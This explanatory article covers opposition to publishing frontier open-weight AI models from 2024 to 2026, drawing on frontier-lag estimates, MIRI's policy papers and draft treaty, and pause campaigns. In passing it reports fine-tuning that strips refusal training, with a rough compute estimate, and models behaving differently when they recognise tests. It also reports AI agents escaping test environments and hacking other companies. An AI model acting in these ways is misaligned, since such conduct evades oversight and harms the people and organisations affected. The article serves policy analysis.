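# Continuing opposition to the open release of frontier AI model weights, 2024–2026

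## What releasing model weights means, and what its firm opponents oppose

A company that has trained an AI model can keep it on its own computers and sell access, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, for anyone to download. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Amazon have all published weights, and so have Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu AI, which now make most of the strongest models with published weights. Some people who work on the risks of AI think nobody should publish the weights of a model at or near the frontier, the highest level of general capability at the time. They are a minority even among those who share their worries. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 blog post whose author is neutral on the question, describes most AI safety organisations as "quietly neutral" and identifies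 none that puts the issue at the centre of its work.

### Weights and fine-tuning

Training a model means adjusting its weights, of which a large model has hundreds of billions, until it turns inputs into useful outputs. This is the expensive part. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review commissioned by governments, puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained model for free, but not the means to repeat the training. Astral Codex Ten recalls that critics of OpenAI's original plan to be open expected in 2016 that AI would consist of algorithms, so that anyone with a copy could become a frontier laboratory. Instead, people with a copy can use the model but cannot easily build a better one.

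Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", but the term usually overstates how open they are. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets people use and change it for any purpose. A fully open-source AI model would come with its weights, its training code and a full account of its training data. Most releases contain little besides the weights, so the narrower term "open-weight" is more accurate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Some releases, including Meta's Llama models, also have restrictive licences.

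The missing parts matter little to the dispute over risk. A person can misuse a model without its training data or training code, and a licence is a weak barrier. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence forbade it. Opponents therefore object to the publication of weights, regardless of what else a developer publishes with them.

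Model weights are so useful, and so hard to police, because people can fine-tune them, which means training a finished model further on additional data at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital can fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and a language community can adapt one to a language that commercial developers neglect. The same procedure can teach a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose also sometimes weakens a model's safety training without the user noticing.

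### What a developer controls, and what it gives up

Under hosted access, the model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and users send it requests through an app or a programming interface. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the weights stay on those computers. Because every request passes through the developer's systems, the developer can monitor use for abuse and run filters to block dangerous requests or answers. It can also check who its customers are and ban those who break the rules. If someone finds a fault after launch, the developer can fix the model for everyone at once or withdraw it.

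In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and restored the earlier version. A few months later, OpenAI published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which users were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues observe that if the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could not have recalled it. The company could have stopped distributing the file, which would have deterred casual users, but existing copies would have kept working.

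The developer also loses its other controls. It can publish its filters along with the weights, but users can leave them off. It cannot see users' requests, and it has no accounts to ban. The only remaining safeguards are those trained into the weights, chiefly a tendency to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning can remove that.

Hosting also allows a developer to choose its users. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that these defenders had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. It also reported that GLM-5.3, whose weights Zhipu AI had published, was strong at building such tools too. Fasano,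 Fleischer and their colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells hosted access and competes with Zhipu, so they have an interest in the comparison. However the two models compare, Zhipu cannot choose who uses GLM-5.3 as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, because the weights are public.

Hosting a model does not make it safe. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that attackers still got past the safeguards of AI systems at a high rate, and researchers have undone safety training through developers' own fine-tuning interfaces. A thief could also copy the weights, although there was no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Publishing the weights also has benefits that hosting cannot match. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists several: users can keep their data on their own machines,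 adapt the model to their needs, and rely on a version that no provider can alter or discontinue. Some safety research, including part of the institute's own, requires access to weights.

### How far open models trail the frontier

The frontier lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model, whose weights the developer does not release, and when it appears in an open-weight model. It limits how long controls on hosted access can restrict a capability. Every estimate counts the days between when a closed model first reached a level of performance and when an open-weight model matched it. The estimates differ in the tests they use and in what they count as a match.

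Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available, found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better, and averaged the time gaps. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a simpler method with a different composite index, counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. Mozilla used data from the evaluation group METR on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

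Two government bodies ran their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a suite of benchmarks. AISI tested only hacking, using 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also covers only hacking, using a specialised version of Epoch's index.

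| Source | Date (2026) | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro, benchmark suite | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | 29 May | Best open model each day, general index | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks completed | about 4.4 months |
| Barry | 16 October | GLM-5.3, hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
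| Raschka | 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 93 days |
| Raschka | 3 December | Amazon Ergo, the best US open model | 177 days |

Part of the spread comes from how a tie is defined. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open model has to score clearly higher, the estimated lag rises from four months to six. The lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by early December only because a month had passed.

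The choice of benchmark probably matters more. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see, than on public ones. Epoch AI suspects that the developers of open models tune them more heavily to the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzes 17 benchmarks, estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, so open models are further behind the strongest model in existence than behind the strongest one on sale.

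Estimates close to a year still circulate, mostly based on older data. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 of a lag of less than one year, beside a chart of 2025 data whose caption gives approximately one year. Casper and colleagues give 6 to 12 months, citing sources from 2024 and 2025. The series that use one method throughout do not show the gap closing fast, although AISI did see the gap in hacking narrow from its range of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, shows the general gap widening slightly, from an average of three months up to October 2025 to four in the first months of 2026. On Raschka's chart, which goes back to 2024, several flagship releases arrived between two and six months behind. For 2026, three to eight months is a fair summary, and the upper half of that range is more reliable for performance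 on unfamiliar problems.

Anyone who downloads a model also needs hardware to run it. The largest open-weight models need a server, and the best one that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below the top of the index that Mozilla uses. But Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

### From releasing everything to building nothing

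The most permissive view on release is that developers should be free to publish whatever they build. The usual argument is that criminals will get capable models anyway, and that everyone else will need such models to defend themselves. More than a hundred companies signed a letter supporting open weights in July 2026, although one can support open weights in general without wanting every model published.

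A stricter position is that developers should release weights only after testing the model. Bengio and colleagues consider this a minimum, and say the tests should account for bad actors who fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models this way by fine-tuning them for harmful purposes, and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

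A stricter view would allow the release of models only below a fixed level of dangerous capability, even if more capable models refuse harmful requests at release. Anthropic, which did not sign the July letter, said that it supports open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Astral Codex Ten found this statement ambiguous, given that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. The tiered scheme of Özcan and colleagues falls between testing and a fixed line. It ties openness to demonstrated safety, so anyone who wants to release a model would have to show that they can keep the risks in check. Others would set the line by marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what existing models and tools already pose.

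Firm opponents hold that nobody should release near-frontier weights under present conditions, whatever the tests of a single model show. People who draw a capability line, by contrast, would allow the release of a frontier model that tested as harmless. One reason firm opponents don't consider such a result sufficient is that it describes the model on the day of release, while other people may go on training it and attaching new tools to it for years.

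The strictest view is that companies should stop building frontier models altogether, open or closed. People who hold it also firmly oppose releasing weights, but a ban on release alone would not satisfy them, because closed laboratories could keep building the models.

Neither position amounts to a ban on open models. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025, and Özcan and colleagues noted that even among the ten most popular, some were about 400 times the size of others. A rule against near-frontier release would affect only a handful of the most capable models. In December 2026 it would surely cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, and also Amazon Ergo if half a year behind the frontier still counts as near. No measurement can establish where "near" ends. Because the frontier moves, a model that is off limits this winter may be well behind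 it in two years, and so be allowed, with every dangerous ability it ever had. Someone who fears a particular ability, such as help with making a pathogen, therefore has reason to want a fixed line too.

Three groups make up most of the firm opposition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants an internationally enforced halt to the development of more capable general AI and has drafted a treaty for it. The pause and stop campaigns, including PauseAI and Stop AI, protest and lobby to stop frontier development. A group of biosecurity experts argues that no safeguard can make a sufficiently capable open model safe against someone who wants to cause a pandemic. Their argument does not depend on any view about superintelligence.

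## MIRI's proposal to halt frontier AI and what it does about released weights

MIRI opposes open release as part of a larger aim, which is to have governments halt the work that leads to superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its staff think ASI built with present methods would most likely wipe out humanity, and they have come to judge open weights largely by whether a halt would still be possible. The institute was founded in 2000 and worked for most of its history on the technical problem of giving AI systems goals compatible with human survival, before beginning to turn to policy in 2023. In 2024 it asked the US government for a rule on releasing weights, but the treaty its researchers drafted in 2025 has no article on the subject.

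### A rule for future releases

In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, asked for comments on AI models with widely available weights. MIRI responded with *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), dated 27 March. MIRI thought existing models were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, so it asked for a precedent for later models, under which developers should release weights only if they can be confident that this will not cause significant harm.

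MIRI described a test of whether a model is safe from misuse. A human evaluator strengthens the model by every feasible means, including fine-tuning, and then tries to get its help with a dangerous task, such as developing a biological weapon. The model may count as safe if the evaluator gets no meaningful help and has good reason to think the attempt drew out everything the model can do. Outside testers should take part, and the tests should cover a range of dangers.

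The rest of the reply gives reasons to doubt that anyone could meet this standard for a powerful model. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, or rule an ability out afterwards, because users keep finding prompting methods and tools that get more out of the same weights. Tests of what a model might do on its own are also weakened because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it. MIRI cited an early example involving Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Researchers might one day examine a model's internals and show that it lacks the mechanisms for, say, finding security flaws. But that guarantee would not last once the weights were public, because someone could train the ability in.

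MIRI firmly opposes open release because of this view of testing. Its rule would allow the release of a harmless frontier model, but MIRI doubts that anyone can show a powerful model to be harmless, or keep it harmless after release.

MIRI also based an argument on the leading companies' own safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let a company build more capable models if it also strengthens security, monitoring, and the models' training to refuse harmful requests. Once a model's weights are published, only the refusal training remains, and users can remove it cheaply. MIRI concluded that, by the logic of both policies, companies should not publish the weights of sufficiently powerful models. The conclusion follows, but it depends on someone correctly judging which models need the protections, and MIRI itself said that both policies involve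 a lot of guesswork about this.

In its reply, MIRI conceded that outside researchers use open weights to study how models work and how to reduce their risks, and called this an important consideration in favour of making the models of 2024 more open. For later models, it suggested that the government invest in limited access to their internals, for instance through the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that supplies researchers with computing power. It also called research on models that resist fine-tuning promising. If that research succeeded, a model that started without dangerous abilities might be safe to publish, but one that already had them would not.

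In its reply, MIRI compared GPT-3.5, which it dated to March 2022, with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model of similar ability from December 2023, and inferred, "at least naively", that open models might trail closed ones by about two years. That estimate was out of date by 2026, when the lag was about three to eight months. A shorter lag makes the danger MIRI describes more urgent and its remedy harder to apply, because governments have only months to act between a closed laboratory showing a dangerous ability and the release of an open model that has it.

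### Four scenarios

Fourteen months after the reply, two members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team considered open release as part of the wider question of how governments might respond to advanced AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four possible responses and lists about 400 related research questions. It gives the team's views, not those of MIRI as a whole.

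In the scenario Barnett and Scher favour, governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. They then use it to impose a halt, which might last decades. In the second scenario, the US government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere else. In the third, called Light-Touch, private companies develop AI with little government interference, much as they do now. In the fourth, great powers keep each other's AI weak by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Barnett and Scher rate each scenario for four kinds of catastrophe, using their own judgement rather than a calculation.

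| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | low | low | low | medium |
| US national project | high | low | high | high |
| Light-Touch | high | high | medium | medium |
| Threat of sabotage | medium | low | high | medium |

Light-Touch is the only scenario with a high rating for misuse, in large part because of open release. Barnett and Scher expect that companies left to themselves will publish the weights of highly capable models, which would "drastically increase" the danger from malicious actors, for instance by helping them develop biological weapons. They doubt that defensive technology could keep up. They call the scenario "extremely unsafe" because of open weights, but also because of racing between companies, theft of closed models by foreign states, and misalignment, a model's pursuit of goals that nobody intended.

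MIRI argues that proliferation, the spread of advanced AI to many actors, is dangerous for two reasons. One is the familiar concern that rogue or careless people could use the technology to cause a pandemic or a major cyberattack, and that foreign rivals could catch up with US companies. The other is more specific to MIRI's proposal for a halt. Even a model that is no use to a terrorist may be dangerous to spread if it can help with AI research, because it increases the number of groups able to do frontier work, all of which a halt would have to cover.

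Barnett and Scher ask how much proliferation would make an Off Switch infeasible. They offer three possible tests for when a model is too dangerous to spread, without choosing among them: it speeds up AI research fivefold, it reaches the "Critical" level in OpenAI's framework, or its release would leave the world unable to build an Off Switch.

The team's short section on proliferation also consists mostly of questions. The team asks whether developers could train a highly capable model that is safe to publish because nobody can fine-tune or trick it into dangerous tasks, and whether hosted access with light monitoring could give people most of the benefits. It also asks which laws governments could use, and whether technical measures such as digital rights management or checks on customers' identities would help. In May 2025, then, the team had a reason to stop the release of some models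 but had not settled how to identify those models or prevent their release.

### The thresholds in the draft treaty

That November, the team published a much more definite proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It sets out the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. The treaty's central rule limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The team would rather limit models by ability, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use computation as a proxy.

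Under the treaty, anyone could train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without permission. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report its plans in advance, open its code and data to inspection, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty took effect. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved.

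The table compares these limits with the estimated computation used to train three open-weight models, two from DeepSeek and one from OpenAI. The last column gives the time 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need to perform each amount.

| Limit or model | Training computation (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | 10²² | 7.3 days |
| Cap on further training of existing models | 10²³ | 73 days |
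| Ban on new training | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 years |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10²⁴ | 8 years |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 5 × 10²⁴ | 10 years |

All three models used three to five times as much training compute as the ban's threshold. They were near the frontier in 2025, but far from the largest models. MIRI's *Summary*, an abridged account of the draft from May 2026, notes that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the first of them GPT-4. The draft would therefore push AI development below its current scale. New general-purpose models would have to use less training compute than DeepSeek-V3, although people could keep using the old ones. Scher and colleagues set the threshold this low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and to leave a margin for better algorithms.

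The times in the table are the number of operations divided by the combined peak speed of 16 H100 chips. One H100 performs up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in AI, so 16 of them perform up to 1.58 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, 10²² operations take about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and the time rises in proportion to the number of operations. Scher and colleagues get the same rate by assuming that the chips run at half their capacity in an 8-bit format, which an H100 handles twice as fast as the 16-bit format.

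The draft treaty would require every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford but nearly all individuals could not. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, since even clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be difficult to find. Someone secretly training a model on 16 H100s could pass the treaty's reporting threshold in about a week, but would need two years to reach the amount of computation it bans.

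That delay would shrink if training methods improved. Scher and colleagues assume, from past trends, that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after one year a lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as good as one that had taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the scale of DeepSeek-V3. After about a year and a half, it would match a model trained at the scale of gpt-oss-120b. Work that first took the secret cluster two years would take eight months with methods one year newer, and less than three months with methods two years newer.

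On this trend, one H100 could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years. A home computer could do that work one to two years later, since MIRI's *Summary* says an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved as much computation as about two years of ordinary progress. For these reasons, the draft also restricts research into better algorithms and chips.

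MIRI had already raised this problem with the NTIA in 2024. It wrote that the necessary computation halves about every eight months (a nearly threefold reduction each year), so regulators would have to keep lowering any threshold. Both figures come from one study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Anson Ho and colleagues, so the second does not confirm the first.

### Weights that are already public

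Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and they expect many of these to have public weights by the time a treaty takes effect. They consider it feasible to prevent large modifications to such models, but not to prevent people from using them. The draft treaty therefore counts any further training of an older model as "post-training" and caps it at 10²³ FLOP, which is a thirtieth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and a fiftieth of that used for gpt-oss-120b. The articles do not specify whether several smaller runs on the same weights would count together toward the cap.

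The cap would hinder someone trying to turn an old model into a much more capable one, but it would do nothing to prevent misuse of the existing model or removal of its safeguards. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, which is ample for stripping out refusals, therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the level at which monitoring begins.

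The rules on chips would not prevent people from running these models either. An unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s would have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for DeepSeek-V3, whose 671 billion parameters need about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Scher and colleagues accept this because they consider continued use of 2025 models tolerable, and they present access to existing AI as one of the plan's attractions.

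None of the draft's fifteen articles mentions publishing weights. A developer could train a new model within the limits, with approval where required, and then release it publicly. The coalition's technical staff could test such a model and pause a training run that worried them, but the draft gives them no explicit power over release. It discusses policy on open weights only in an appendix of preparatory steps, which suggests that the United States work with China on standards for open models and for testing them, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The draft thus restricts building models more than a ban on open release would, but restricts publishing them less.

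### Why the halt has to come first

This leniency depends on timing. Scher and colleagues insist that governments stop development before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference (running the finished model) alone. After that point, limits on training would not be enough, and governments would also have to control how people use existing models. The same goes for a model that could automate much of AI research, since it could find more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware.

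Controlling inference is much harder than controlling training. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange data far faster than inference does, so inspectors could prevent training but still allow inference by connecting chips with slow cables. Harmless and dangerous uses of a model don't differ physically in this way, so an inspector would have to know what the model was being asked to do. Companies already watch for users who seek help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether this monitoring is comprehensive or would stay reliable as models improve.

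A government could order a company to switch off a closed model, but nobody could switch off every copy of a model whose weights had been published. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would also run on clusters too small for the draft treaty to cover. Open release would therefore turn one laboratory's mistake into a lasting problem for every government that wanted to enforce a halt. This is probably the strongest reason for a supporter of the treaty to oppose open release today, even though the treaty does not mention it. It carries less weight with people who think a halt will never happen, because they don't believe open release takes away a real option.

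### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that governments will not agree. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough. They reply that leaders who understood the danger would act, since even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough. They also sketch a path that starts with small steps, such as secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. In its *Summary*, MIRI adds that political will often appears suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. That is a good reason to have a draft ready, but it does not show that adoption is likely. The early stages would also take time, and apart from the suggested talks on standards, nothing in them would slow the release of more capable open models.

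Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They defend it as unavoidable because AI improves through both computing power and algorithms, so progress could continue through one if only the other were limited. They would exempt work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. They think enforcement is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But they also estimate that millions of people, possibly tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Their main precedent is a 1946 US law that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but they note that its constitutionality remains unsettled where private parties create the information.

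A treaty that gathers chips into monitored sites, inspects training runs and tracks researchers could also serve an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but argue that the present course carries a greater one, since a private company might build superintelligence controlled by one to ten people. They suggest that shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency would limit abuse. This argument will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence soon and expect it to give its builders overwhelming power. Others will compare the treaty with a less frightening alternative, in which several companies compete and many people hold capable models. Barnett and Scher had considered the claim that Light-Touch development would spread power more evenly, and found the net effect unclear. Their table lists a medium risk of a lasting bad regime for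 both the halt and Light-Touch.

### What MIRI has said in 2026

MIRI's 2026 publications give open weights little attention. The *Summary* keeps every threshold from the draft but does not mention open weights. The posts MIRI featured on its website that autumn included a memo on China's willingness to discuss AI governance and a statement by Scher, endorsed by MIRI's leaders, on the threat from superintelligence. MIRI did not introduce any of the featured posts as being about open weights.

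Events that year nevertheless cast some doubt on the draft's assumption that governments can still act before there is a model that is dangerous merely to run. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount some of them in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name. (So8res is the username of Nate Soares, MIRI's president, who wrote the book with Eliezer Yudkowsky.) By March, they write, Anthropic had "stumbled upon nation-state-level hacking ability" in its Mythos model. In May, AI agents at OpenAI began to escape from their test environments, and in July they hacked other companies. Open-weight models have since gained strong hacking abilities too, as the release of GLM-5.3 showed.

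Whether the draft's deadline has passed depends on what counts as dangerous. Break-ins at a few companies fall short of the catastrophe that Scher and colleagues had in mind. Danielms (2026) argues in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that today's open models are still safe by their other criterion, the automation of AI research. Danielms, who works for a company that serves such models, fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, and wants the law to stop frontier development. But danielms argues that current open models aren't intelligent enough and can't work for long enough to start this process, and that groups outside the leading laboratories lack the computing power for it. Danielms therefore concludes that stopping frontier development "does not require banning open weight models".

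The articles of MIRI's draft are consistent with that conclusion if the halt comes soon. If it does not, and open models stay a few months behind closed ones, an open model able to automate AI research could be public within a year of the first closed model that can do so, and the draft provides no way to stop people from running it.

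## What the pause and stop campaigns say about open models

The campaigns that want to stop frontier AI by law or treaty share MIRI's main aim and pay even less attention to open weights. Their proposals would still block most near-frontier releases, because nobody could build or deploy a near-frontier model without permission. One protest, in September 2023, did focus on open release. In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)*, Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, called people to Meta's San Francisco office to demand that the company stop publishing model weights.

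### What the groups demand

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in May 2023, wants a worldwide pause on the development of frontier models. In a policy proposal dated 9 October, PauseAI (2024) called for a treaty that all UN members would sign, with an international agency to carry it out. Developers would need the agency's approval to train models above a certain size, perhaps a billion parameters, and, after testing, to deploy models. Nobody could train a general model more powerful than GPT-4 unless they could guarantee its safety. A model would count as more powerful if it had more than 10¹² parameters, used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or was likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Four months later, PauseAI (2025) replaced the last criterion with a score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Neither version mentions open weights.

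PauseAI mainly worries about models that nobody has built yet. In its *FAQ*, written when GPT-4 was still a leading model, the group said that current models were not an existential threat and that most of the next ones probably wouldn't be either. Its worry about future models is a reason to stop training more powerful ones, whether or not anyone publishes their weights.

PauseAI deliberately keeps its demand narrow, and a campaign against open weights would give it a second demand and a new set of opponents. Writing for the group in 2026, da Rui and Fournes argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand" and cannot rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies. They leave most of the policy drafting to organisations such as ControlAI and MIRI, and try to show politicians that voters care.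 Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told them at a conference in Brussels that February that she agreed with them but wanted more public support. A London protest that they call the largest yet on AI safety drew 300 people. In March, PauseAI members also joined a march of nearly 200 people in San Francisco that called on the leading companies to pause together, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026).

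PauseAI US is a separate organisation from PauseAI, which withdrew its endorsement of the US group in 2026. The discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* is about whether campaigners should attack the character of people who work at AI companies, and does not cover open models. In *PauseAI US*, its profile on the Points of Light volunteering website, the US group asks that nobody build powerful AI systems until people know how to keep them safe, and supports regulating chips. The group called a rally outside the US Capitol for 13 April 2026, announced in *PauseAI Capitol Day of Action*, to demand rules on unsafe superintelligent AI.

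ControlAI lobbies lawmakers to prohibit the development of superintelligence and has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials in support of such a ban. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, partly through licensing. Stop AI, a group known for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices, wants a permanent ban. These demands would apply to open and closed developers alike, but they do not show what either group thinks about publishing the weights of weaker models.

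The same is true of the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also funds PauseAI, organised in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Someone could sign it and still publish the weights of every model short of superintelligence. According to the blogger thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Dean Ball and Sriram Krishnan objected on other grounds, arguing that stopping superintelligence would take a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. thezvi doubts that the only choice is between such a body and building superintelligence as fast as possible.

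### How a pause would block open release

A cap on training is the simplest restriction on open models, because a developer cannot publish a model it never trained. PauseAI's compute limit of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b would all have met PauseAI's limits on compute and size. Its limit on ability is stricter, set at about the level of GPT-4, a model from March 2023. Open models trail closed ones by less than a year, so the leading open models of 2026 are far beyond that level. PauseAI can still say that most existing AI would stay legal, because most models are small, but nobody could train a successor to any of today's leading open models without first guaranteeing its safety.

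PauseAI explains in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that it added the capability test to catch dangerous smaller models. It concedes that this rule is tricky to enforce because of the same unpredictability that led MIRI to limit computation instead.

Under PauseAI's proposal, developers would also need approval to deploy a model, and would get it only if the model had no dangerous capabilities. The proposal does not define deployment, but the agency would surely have to include publishing the weights, or developers could avoid the rule by releasing them. Its testers would then have to judge what other people could later train the model to do, a difficulty MIRI described to the NTIA in 2024. Even after a model was approved, if fine-tuning counts as a training run, anyone who downloaded and fine-tuned a model of more than a billion parameters would need the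 agency's permission. MIRI's draft does not restrict small fine-tuning jobs.

PauseAI also wants to hold developers liable for crimes people commit with their models. Liability would discourage open release even where the agency allowed it, because a developer cannot monitor or ban users of published weights.

Meindertsma helped write a more technical plan that relies on controlling chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "pause button" for large training runs, made up of eleven mechanisms taken mostly from MIRI's researchers. One of these, model locking, would amount to a ban on unapproved open release. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and only authorised chips could decrypt and run the model. The developer could test it, but nobody could use it elsewhere, even if the locked weights were published, until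 an oversight body supplied the key. To release a working open model, a developer would have to persuade that body to remove the lock permanently.

Al Ramiah and colleagues present model locking as a protection against theft and premature release, and do not discuss open-weight models as such. They acknowledge that locking would not prevent misuse by the developer. It also requires chip changes, which they expect to take one to five years.

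Offline licensing, another mechanism that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, could affect models that are already public. A chip performs a fixed number of operations, then stops or slows down until its owner gets a new licence. The purpose is to prevent large training runs, but the chip would also count the operations used to run a downloaded model. They think a firmware update could add this to existing chips within a year, although well-resourced users might be able to tamper with it.

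PauseAI comes closest to discussing open weights when it writes about software. Its proposals suggest limits on publishing more efficient training methods. In *Building the Pause Button*, PauseAI grants that software is easy to copy, but points out that governments already ban some information, such as child pornography, and could use the same means against "dangerous AI software". The same argument could support a ban on possessing certain model weights, but PauseAI applied it only to methods of training and running models.

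A bill that US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 shows how such rules might look in law. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Outsiders can modify published weights far more freely than hosted ones, so this clause would probably affect open models most, although the summary never mentions them. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities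 and the destruction of any superintelligence. Nobody could do either to every copy of a published model, so the department would have a strong reason to refuse open release. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

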